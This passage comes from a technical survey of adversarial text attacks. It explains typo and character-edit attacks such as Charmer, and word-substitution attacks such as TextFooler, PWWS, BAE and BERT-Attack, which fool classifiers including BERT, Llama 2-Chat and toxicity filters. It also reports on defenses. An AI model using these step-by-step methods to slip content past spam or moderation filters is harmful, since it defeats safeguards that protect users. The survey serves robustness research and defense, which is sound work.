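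Simple edits like these are still standard tests. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) includes added spaces and deleted, swapped, inserted and substituted characters in its evaluation of text-message spam filters.

### Typos that nobody chose

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, measured how the kinds of typing errors people make by accident affect translation. They swapped two adjacent letters in every word of four letters or more ("noise" becomes "nosie"), or replaced one letter in every word with a neighboring key ("noide"). They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score of one leading German-English system fell from 34.2 to 3.4 with swaps and to 0.6 with keyboard typos. With real human errors, which they had for about 40% of the words, it scored 10.7.

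Character noise also hurts models when it is lighter than an error in every word, a rate few people reach. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced 5% of the characters in IMDB reviews with those on neighboring keys. BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.93 to 0.79, even though they had added the same noise to the training data.

A single typo does much more harm in a well-chosen word than in a random one. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, put one keyboard typo into each sentence of a sentiment test set on which BERT was 92.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the largest gradient, 86.1% when it was in a random word and 91.7% when it was in the word with the smallest gradient. Even the random condition was partly an attack, because the program tried several typos in the chosen word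 and kept the most harmful one. With ten typos, random placement did more harm than choosing the largest gradients, reducing accuracy to 39.3% compared with 53.0%. The gradient method kept selecting words it had already misspelled.

### Why a misspelling has such a large effect

A word-level model replaces "terrib1e" with its marker for unknown words and so loses the word that decides the label. This explains why the kind of misspelling made little difference when Gao and colleagues attacked their word-level network.

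BERT uses a subword tokenizer, which breaks an unfamiliar word into pieces that are in its vocabulary. It looks for the longest entry that matches the start of the word, splits it off and repeats the search on the remainder. Kumar and colleagues give this example, in which ## marks a piece that continues a word:

| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |

During training, the model learned a vector for "nature" from the many sentences that contain it. The three pieces of the misspelled word have their own vectors, learned from other words, and together they do not approximate the meaning of "nature". Some typos do less damage. For example, "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which keeps both pieces of the correctly spelled word. Sun and colleagues, who give this example, found that inserting letters did the least damage and hitting the wrong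 key did the most.

There is evidence that models reading smaller units handle random errors better. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to noise. *CharacterBERT* (2020), a version of BERT that builds its word vectors from characters, was less than one F1 point ahead of BERT on clean medical text and about five points ahead when 40% of the test words were misspelled.

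When an attacker chooses the errors, the opposite can hold. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried every allowed one-character edit on sentiment classifiers. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level recurrent network, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-level one and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT. The word-level model treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" as the same input, so the attacker effectively has one option for that word. The other two models receive a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

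### Charmer: a more thorough search

DeepWordBug and TextBugger save queries by trying only a few misspellings of each word. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how many successful attacks this misses. Its attack, Charmer, treats every character, every gap between characters and both ends of the text as positions, so "Hello" has 11. It puts a space at each position (or removes the space already there) and records the effect on the loss. At the 20 positions with the largest effect, it tries every character in the alphabet as well as deletion. It keeps the most damaging edit, then scores all the positions again and repeats the process, making at most ten edits on most datasets.

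Sentences in SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels, have 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 70 characters, one edit would take about 214 + 20 × 71 = 1,634 queries, compared with roughly 15,200 to try every character at every position. DeepWordBug needs about one query per word. The table compares the attacks on SST-2 and includes the average edit distance of their results. The Llama column uses a faster version of Charmer that tries characters at only one position per edit.

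| Attack | Success on BERT | Edit distance | Success on Llama 2-Chat 7B | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

Charmer could change BERT's answer on almost every sentence the model had classified correctly by misspelling one or two characters, and the older attacks had often failed to find these edits. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with more pretraining, was no safer, with an attack success rate of 99.5%. Part of Charmer's lead may come from looser rules. Unlike TextBugger, it doesn't require a minimum sentence similarity, and it can turn "not" into "now", so some of its edits may change the correct label. Its examples also transferred poorly to other models. Newer language models cope well with heavy character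 noise, according to *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), but that finding doesn't cover edits chosen to fool the model.

### Correcting the spelling first

One defense is to correct spelling before classifying the text. When Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's output through a Microsoft spelling checker, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.2% against Azure on movie reviews, and from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective.

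Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for this purpose. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the counts of the letters between them, ignoring their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network takes the whole sentence in this form and predicts the intended words. When it does not recognize a word, the corrector can use a second network trained on a larger collection of reviews, or insert a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy on movie reviews.

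| Defense | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Off-the-shelf spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognizer with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognizer with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word raised the corrector's word error rate from 6.9% to 10.6%, but it still gave the best protection because it left the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. It did more harm in a task where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, lowering accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it replaced correctly spelled names.

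These results cover at most two edits, all to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker put a typo in every word, and BERT with this corrector kept only 35.3% accuracy on average over six tasks. The paper's alternative, RobEn, groups words that share possible typos and gives each group a single code. The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the code of "at", the more common word. Larger groups protect against more typos but leave the model unable to distinguish more words. Each sentence has so few possible encodings that a program can check them all, and BERT with RobEn kept 71.3% accuracy against every allowed combination of typos.

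That guarantee covers only the allowed typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer under the restrictions common to both defenses, which included keeping the first and last letters unchanged and using only lowercase English letters. It succeeded against RobEn 0.96% of the time, but the rate rose to 98.1% when they lifted only the lowercase rule. Against the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, Charmer succeeded 70.3% of the time with the restrictions and 100% without them. A real attacker has no reason to obey such rules, and TextBugger's "fo0lish" breaks the lowercase rule by using a zero.

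Training on Charmer's edits worked better than the adversarial training that Pruthi and colleagues tried. It cut the success rate of one-edit attacks on BERT from 64.0% to 20.3%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.4% to 87.2% and gave no protection against TextFooler's word swaps. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) instead trained convolutional classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under any edits up to a given distance, at any position. On AG's News, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8% of items against one edit and 13.9% against two.

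## Word substitution: which word to replace and with what

Word-substitution attacks replace words with others of similar meaning. Because the replacements are correctly spelled, a spelling checker offers no protection. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these attacks, TextFooler. In one of the paper's examples, a critic complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed a recurrent network's label for the review from negative to positive.

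Like the score-based character attacks, TextFooler first ranks the words in the text by importance. It then looks for a replacement for each word in turn.

### Ranking the words

TextFooler measures a word's importance as TextBugger does, by deleting it and running the model on what remains. Let X be the text, X∖w the text without the word w, Y the correct label and F_Y the probability that the model gives to Y. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in that probability:

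I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the answer to some other label Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The second formula ranks a word higher if the model's answer depends on it. With only two labels, Z gains exactly what Y loses, so the score is twice the drop in Y.

TextFooler then removes stop words from the ranking. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot replace these negations.

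Most of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking words by importance. Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on randomly chosen words, changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of one-sentence movie reviews, was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler chose the words by importance. On AG's News, it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%.

Other attacks rank words slightly differently. For example, *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) ranks them with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by fitting a simple model to many copies of the text with some words removed.

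### From 50 neighbors to one replacement

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler collects the 50 words with the most similar embeddings. It uses counter-fitted embeddings, introduced in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), because ordinary embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive". Counter-fitting takes existing embeddings and uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms apart, while keeping words near their original neighbors. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

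TextFooler filters the 50 neighbors and picks one as follows:

1. Drop any word whose embedding has a cosine similarity to the original word's below a threshold, δ.
2. Drop any word that is a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining word into the text and compare the result with the earlier text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Drop the word if the similarity is not above a second threshold, ε.
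4. Run the target model on each text that is left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and move on to the next word in the ranking.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

Take the review "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful", and suppose that a model gives it a probability of 0.80 of being positive. This probability and all the other numbers in the example are invented. TextFooler deletes each of the nine words in turn, with these results for the four that are not stop words:

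| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| delightful | 0.35 | (0.80 − 0.35) + (0.65 − 0.20) = 0.90 |
| cast | 0.72 | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 |
| plot | 0.78 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 |
| thin | 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 |

Deleting "delightful" changes the predicted label to negative, so the second formula applies. TextFooler tries to replace this word first. The part-of-speech check removes "pleasure" and the sentence encoder removes "tasty", which leaves three candidates. The probability of "positive" is 0.74 with "lovely", 0.70 with "charming" and 0.58 with "enchanting". None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "enchanting", which lowers the probability the most, and then tries to replace "cast".

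Once "enchanting" has been substituted, the probability of "positive" is 0.55 with "ensemble", 0.46 with "casting" and 0.41 with "troupe", so either of the last two makes the model predict "negative". TextFooler chooses "casting", even though "troupe" lowers the probability further, because the sentence encoder scores that text as closer to the original (0.95 against 0.91). The result is "The plot is thin but the casting is enchanting", which a human reader would still call positive. The attack changed two of the nine words and used 16 queries, ten for the ranking and six for the candidates.

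### The thresholds in the paper and in the code

Jin and colleagues' paper gives the word-similarity threshold δ as 0.7, but *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists it as 0.5. A comment in TextAttack's code also gives 0.5, based on Jin and colleagues' released code and on test runs. The lower threshold allows looser synonyms, which makes the attack easier and its output worse.

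According to the same comment, the released program also contains a mistake in the sentence check, which does not divide the angle between the two sentence vectors by π. This mistake made the attack stricter. The intended threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees, which is hardly a restriction, but the program allows only 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.878).

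Other details make it looser. Both the paper's pseudocode and TextAttack's version compare each candidate text with the text as edited so far, so several small permitted changes can add up to a large one. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence check on texts of fewer than 15 words, which would include the nine-word review above. Its part-of-speech check lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This may explain one of the errors Jin and colleagues report, in which a man who "is biking" became a man who "is motorcycle".

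### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test items from each dataset. In SNLI's sentence pairs, the attack changed only the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Average words | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp restaurant and business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
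| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

These accuracies correspond to attack success rates of 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. The attack changed about three words in a typical MR sentence and 13 in a typical IMDB review. Older networks were even less robust than BERT. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.0% after the attack changed only 3.5% of the words.

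Most of the edits worked mainly on the model they were made for. When Jin and colleagues gave the convolutional and recurrent networks the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the networks still classified 84% and 85% of them correctly. The edits transferred better on SNLI, where two other models classified 58% and 55% of BERT's adversarial examples correctly.

The researchers also had native English speakers judge 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI, with two judges on each task. They rated grammar from 1 to 5. They scored meaning as 1 if the altered text was similar to the original, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if it was dissimilar.

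| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.91 | 0.86 |

These are good scores, but the MR texts tested were ones that had fooled the recurrent network, which took slightly fewer changes to fool than BERT, so the test did not cover the movie reviews behind the BERT result. The 15% disagreement on SNLI also suggests that some of the counted successes were not adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues give an example with a premise about a running kid. If the attack changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the premise no longer entails it, and a model that answers "neutral" is right. In a separate evaluation by Morris and colleagues, judges were on average "not sure" that TextFooler's edits kept the meaning.

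Many bad replacements occur because an embedding gives each word a single vector for all its senses, so the word's neighbors may be synonyms of the wrong sense. TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", using a synonym for "show" in the sense of "prove". The sentence encoder filters out some of these errors. When the attack altered a description of computer-animated faces as "very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the encoder and with "affective", which is at least an adjective, when the encoder was used. Removing this check made the attack more effective, lowering BERT's accuracy on MR to 6.2%.

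### WordNet synonyms and PWWS

A thesaurus is a more obvious source of synonyms than an embedding. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses WordNet, a large database of English that groups words by meaning. Its attack, PWWS, also ranks words differently from TextFooler. TextFooler scores a word by how much deleting it hurts the model's prediction, but an important word may have no synonym that hurts it much. PWWS therefore tests the synonyms before deciding which words to replace first.

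For each word i, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and records the drop as ΔP_i. It also measures the word's saliency, S_i, which is the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The priority of the word is

H_i = ΔP_i × e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

PWWS then makes the replacements in order of priority until the label changes. The sum in the denominator is the same for every word, so the order depends only on ΔP_i × e^(S_i). Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.5 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0 and a synonym that lowers it by 0.20. The first word scores 0.10 × 1.65 = 0.165 and the second scores 0.20, so PWWS replaces the second word first. Saliency is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so it usually affects the order less than the synonym's effect on the probability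 does.

The PWWS order needs far fewer replacements than ranking words by saliency alone. Ren and colleagues tested both on a convolutional network that was 86.6% accurate on IMDB. Ranking by saliency alone cut accuracy to 9.6% and replaced 14.4% of the words, while PWWS cut it to 5.5% and replaced 3.8%. PWWS needs more queries before the first edit, because it has to test every synonym of every word. It was much less effective on AG's News, where a similar network kept 56.7% accuracy.

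WordNet provides some exact synonyms, such as "atomic" for "nuclear" in a news item about South Korea. It lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them, so it can make the same kind of mistake as TextFooler. For example, PWWS changed "a great show" to "a big show". Simpler attacks that Ren and colleagues ran with the same synonym lists turned "sleep" into "quietus" and "story" into "taradiddle". Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether PWWS's replacements preserved meaning. The average was 3.83 when the workers saw only the two words and 2.70 when they saw them in context, which suggests that many of the synonyms were valid only for another sense.

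PWWS also replaces named entities, such as people and places, with the most frequent entity of the same type in texts with other labels. The rule appears to cover numbers as well. One reviewer wrote "i gave this movie 1/10", and after PWWS changed the score to 7, the model classified the review as positive. The correct label is probably still negative, since the reviewer still tells people not to watch the film, but the attack removed one of the clearest signs of it.

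In the paper's human evaluation, workers correctly labeled 98% of one set of original IMDB reviews and 93% of the altered versions. On AG's News, their accuracy fell from 63.9% to 58.0%.

### Shared units of meaning in HowNet

WordNet has no synonyms for many words. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, looked for replacements in HowNet, a database that describes the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Their attack, SememePSO, can replace one word with another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. The program adjusts the new word's ending to fit the sentence.

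WordNet had no substitutes for "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish". The embedding method of Alzantot and colleagues, which filters neighbors with a language model, produced "tart" and "cake" but also "apple" and "shoemaker". HowNet gave 63 words, including "cake", "pizza", "ham" and "popcorn". Most of them fit the sentence and none affects its sentiment, but replacing "pie" with "ham" changes what the sentence means. HowNet describes words with only 2,000 units of meaning, so words in the same category often share a description without being synonyms. This change in meaning matters little in sentiment analysis, but much more in a task where the model has to compare facts.

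To compare the sources fairly, Zang and colleagues ran all three with the same greedy search against BERT.

| Source of replacements | Candidates per word (SST-2) | Success on IMDB | Success on SST-2 | Success on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a language-model filter | 3.3 | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| WordNet | 3.1 | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet | 11.0 | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |

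A swarm search, which works on many edited texts at once, raised HowNet's success rate on SST-2 to 91.2%. Human judges gave the original label to 72.0% of the resulting texts, compared with 90.0% of unaltered ones. The complete embedding and WordNet attacks scored 74.5% and 66.5%, and the differences between the three attacks were not statistically significant. So HowNet provided more successful edits without a measurable loss of quality. But when the researchers relaxed the embedding method's limits to raise its success rate on SST-2 to 83.5%, the share of texts that kept their label fell to 56.5%.

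### Words from a masked language model

Embeddings, WordNet and HowNet supply replacements without regard to the rest of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, illustrate the problem with "The restaurant service was poor". A list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke", which makes no sense here, while a program that uses the context could choose "terrible". Their attack hides the word and uses BERT, in its original form as a masked language model, to fill the gap.

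The words that BERT proposes fit the sentence but may not mean the same as the hidden word. With the last word hidden, "the food was good" and "the food was bad" give BERT the same input, so it proposes the same words for both. Training teaches BERT to give a high probability to every word that people often write in that position, including both "good" and "bad". Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, note that a model may likewise propose "hate" or "dislike" for "love" in "I love this movie".

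The attack makes this worse because it looks for the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label. In sentiment analysis, that candidate will often be an antonym, and it is not an error for the model to change its answer in response.

**BAE** takes BERT's top 50 proposals and filters them with the sentence encoder and a part-of-speech check. It can also insert a word next to an existing one. On MR, replacement alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, insertion alone to 32.1%, and doing both at each position to 19.2%.

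BAE's sentences read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". The combined version of BAE changed it to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the model classified as negative even though the new words made the review more favorable. But some of BAE's changes weaken the original, as when "great" became "decent" in a comment about a waiter. Across three datasets, annotators assigned the original sentiment to 84% to 85% of the texts from BAE's replacement version, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's, and 90% to 96% of unaltered texts.

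The sentence encoder was a weak check on the altered texts. It gave the combined version higher similarity scores than the replacement version, but annotators found the combined version's texts less natural and less likely to keep their sentiment. Inserting words leaves more of the original text in place, which raises the score regardless of what the new words mean.

BERT-Attack gives BERT the complete sentence, including the word to be replaced, and takes its top predictions at each position as candidates. The original word can therefore influence the predictions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Using the complete sentence also saves time, because one run of BERT provides candidates for the whole text. If BERT splits a word into pieces, the attack tries combinations of new pieces and keeps the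 most plausible ones. For sentiment analysis, it uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms.

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words with 454 queries per review. TextFooler reached 13.6% with more changes and more than twice as many queries. In one good substitution, "plot" replaced "story" in a complaint about a television adaptation. In another review, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", which is grammatical but suggests the praise is excessive.

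The dictionary does not help when the label depends on something other than sentiment. In one example from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs like SNLI's, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies", the hypothesis is that all of them do, and the original label is contradiction. BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the model predicted "neutral", which is defensible because many rooms could be all of them. Human accuracy on MNLI fell from 90% on the original pairs to 70% on the altered ones, compared with a fall from 91% to 85% on IMDB. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

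**CLARE**, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, uses a smaller version of RoBERTa and considers three kinds of edit at each position:

- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- Insert adds a gap after a word and fills it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
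- Merge hides two neighboring words behind a single gap, as when "cybersecurity chief" becomes "chief". CLARE merges only within noun phrases, which keeps the result more grammatical.

A candidate must be probable enough in its context, and the edited text must be similar enough to the original according to the sentence encoder. CLARE picks the most damaging edit at each position, then applies these edits in order of damage until the label changes. Like PWWS, it ranks positions by the effect of the actual edit, whereas BAE and BERT-Attack rank them before choosing the new words.

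On AG's News, CLARE succeeded against BERT 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words. In the same test, BERT-Attack succeeded 63.4% of the time and changed 7.9%, and TextFooler succeeded 56.1% of the time and changed 23.3%. Limiting CLARE to one kind of edit lowered its success rate to 68.1% for insertions, 66.7% for replacements and 47.2% for merges. Removing the requirement that a word be probable in its context raised the success rate to 95.7% but made the texts much less fluent.

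Judges who compared 300 pairs of altered news items preferred CLARE's version on meaning in 56% of their answers and TextFooler's in 16%. They correctly labelled 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals. One successful replacement changed "live television" to "cable television" in an item about mobile phones, which alters a fact but leaves the subject of the story clear. Insertions can change the meaning more. In an MNLI premise about a girl trying to cast a spell, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". The original premise implies that the spell failed, while the new one leaves open that it worked. The hypothesis mentions her frustration "when the spell didn't work", so the edit changes the fact on which the two sentences have to agree.

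### Requiring both context and similarity

Masked language models use context and counter-fitted embeddings separate synonyms from antonyms, so an attack can combine them. Maheshwary and colleagues gave BERT the original sentence followed by a copy with the word hidden, so that its proposals would take the original word into account. They then removed any proposal whose counter-fitted embedding was too far from the original word's. Their attack changed "a portrait of grace" to "a sketch of beauty", where TextFooler had produced "a spitting of grace". On IMDB, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words, so the extra check did not make it weaker than TextFooler. The researchers say that some of its candidates are still not synonyms.

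Hauser and colleagues tested how much the other attacks depend on dissimilar words. They ran TextAttack's implementations of three of them against BERT, then ran them again requiring each new word to have a counter-fitted similarity above 0.5 to the word it replaced, the same limit as in TextFooler's code.

| Attack | AG's News, no added rule | AG's News, with the rule | Yelp, no added rule | Yelp, with the rule |
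|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

BAE's rates were low even before the change, probably in part because TextAttack's version requires a sentence similarity of 0.936, compared with 0.8 in the original paper and 0.2 in BERT-Attack. Embedding similarity is an imperfect test of meaning, so the rule must also exclude some good replacements, but the fall is too large for those exclusions to explain all of it. When limited to words with similar embeddings, BAE almost never succeeded.

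## Searching for a combination of substitutions

A word-substitution attack usually needs several replacements that work together, and there are far too many combinations to test every one. If each word of a 20-word review has ten options (the original and nine substitutes), the review has 10^20 possible versions. Testing a thousand of them per second would take about three billion years.

### Greedy search and beam search

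Greedy search, which TextFooler uses, chooses a replacement for one word before moving on to the next. For the 20-word review, TextFooler needs 21 queries to rank the words and nine more for each word it replaces, so replacing three words takes 48 queries.

Greedy search never revisits a choice, so it can miss a combination whose first step looks unpromising. In this invented example, the attacker has two substitutes for "solid" and one for "brisk":

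| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a solid cast in a brisk comedy | 0.80 |
| a sturdy cast in a brisk comedy | 0.70 |
| a firm cast in a brisk comedy | 0.75 |
| a sturdy cast in a rapid comedy | 0.62 |
| a firm cast in a rapid comedy | 0.45 |

Greedy search keeps "sturdy" because that word lowers the probability more than "firm" does, but it then cannot get the probability below 0.62. Beam search with a width of two keeps both versions, extends each, and finds one with a probability of 0.45.

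The wider search needs more queries. Without a ranking, beam search tests every substitute for every word, which takes 180 queries for the first edit of the 20-word review. With a width of four, it then needs up to 4 × 171 queries for the second edit and 4 × 162 for the third, or up to about 1,500 in total. HotFlip's beam search avoids most of these queries by using gradients to estimate the effect of each edit.

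### Spending fewer queries on the ranking

For a long text, the ranking alone takes many queries, one per word. BinarySelect, an earlier method, removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more, and repeats this until one word is left. It can miss an important word in the half it discards.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. Their Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts and keeps subdividing the most important one until it has at most 10% of the original words. It then tests the remaining words individually. With N = 3, the search narrows a 216-word review to 72, 24 and then 8 words, so finding the first word to replace takes 9 + 8 = 17 queries instead of 216. A variant starts by dividing the text into sentences. Dynamic Select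 uses a separate set of texts to learn which N works best for each text length.

The reduction in queries is smaller for a complete attack, because the attacker still has to test synonyms. On IMDB reviews, the sentence variant needed 362 queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, compared with 425 for greedy ranking. It succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for greedy ranking, and changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. The paper's headline example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Dynamic Select alone needed more queries than greedy ranking on DistilBERT. On Llama 3, greedy ranking took 430 queries and the best new variant took 415.

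An attacker can also learn good substitutions in advance. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) attacked many IMDB reviews, recorded which substitutions helped to flip the label and compiled a scored dictionary for each direction of the flip. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for example, helps make a positive review look negative, but the reverse swap does not reliably do the opposite. Given a new review, the attack applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes, then undoes any it does not need.

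This took 27.5 queries per review against BERT, not counting those used to build the dictionary, and succeeded 99.7% of the time. The paper estimates that a full IMDB dictionary requires scoring about 250,000 pairs of words and substitutes, which would add at least 250 queries per review if spread over the 1,000 reviews tested. An attacker can avoid sending those queries to the target by building the dictionary on a similar model. With a dictionary built this way, the attack needed 30 queries and succeeded 99.3% of the time. Five English teachers gave the altered texts their original label 95.6% of the time, but often called them "clunky" or "unnatural".

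### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on many versions of a text at once and combines the edits of the most successful ones. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used one to push a model toward a chosen wrong label:

1. **Population.** Make 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed. For each version, pick a word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors. Find up to eight neighbors in counter-fitted embeddings, keep the four that a language model rates as most plausible in context, and insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
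2. **Fitness.** Use the probability of the wrong label as each version's fitness. Stop if the fittest version already fools the model.
3. **Crossover.** Copy the fittest version into the next generation and fill the other 59 places with children. For each child, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, then take the word at each position from one parent or the other at random.
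4. **Mutation.** Change a word in each child by the procedure in step 1, then return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

Crossover can find the combination that greedy search missed above. If the parents are "a firm cast in a brisk comedy" and "a solid cast in a rapid comedy", one child in four will inherit both edits.

The attack targeted a recurrent network with 90% accuracy on IMDB. The researchers shortened the reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of the words. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one scathing review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and also replaced two neutral words, and the model then classified the review as positive. On SNLI, where the hypotheses average nine words, the success rate was 70%.

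As a baseline, Alzantot and colleagues applied the word-changing step repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on only 52% of the IMDB reviews, so maintaining a population clearly helped. But the baseline chose words at random, so the comparison does not show that a genetic algorithm beats a greedy search that ranks words. The genetic algorithm also needs many queries. With four candidates per change and 60 versions per generation, it can make about 5,000 queries on one text.

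Twenty volunteers labeled the sentiment of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. They rated the similarity of the original and altered reviews at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), which is slightly closer to "very similar" than the midpoint of 2.5.

GAversary, a genetic attack described in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), drops most of the rules on what counts as a synonym. It selects words whose embeddings suit the surrounding words, without checking part of speech or sentence similarity. The paper compares it with BAE and the gradient-guided A2T on one-sentence movie reviews from MR.

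| Attack on BERT | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.2% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but it had the loosest rules and used the most queries, so we can't tell from the table whether its search is better. TextFooler's greedy search had already lowered the accuracy of a similar BERT classifier further on this dataset. Singh and colleagues did not report human ratings, and their examples include some clear errors, such as changing "over the screen" to "over per screen" and replacing Melbourne with other Australian cities.

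### Particle swarm search

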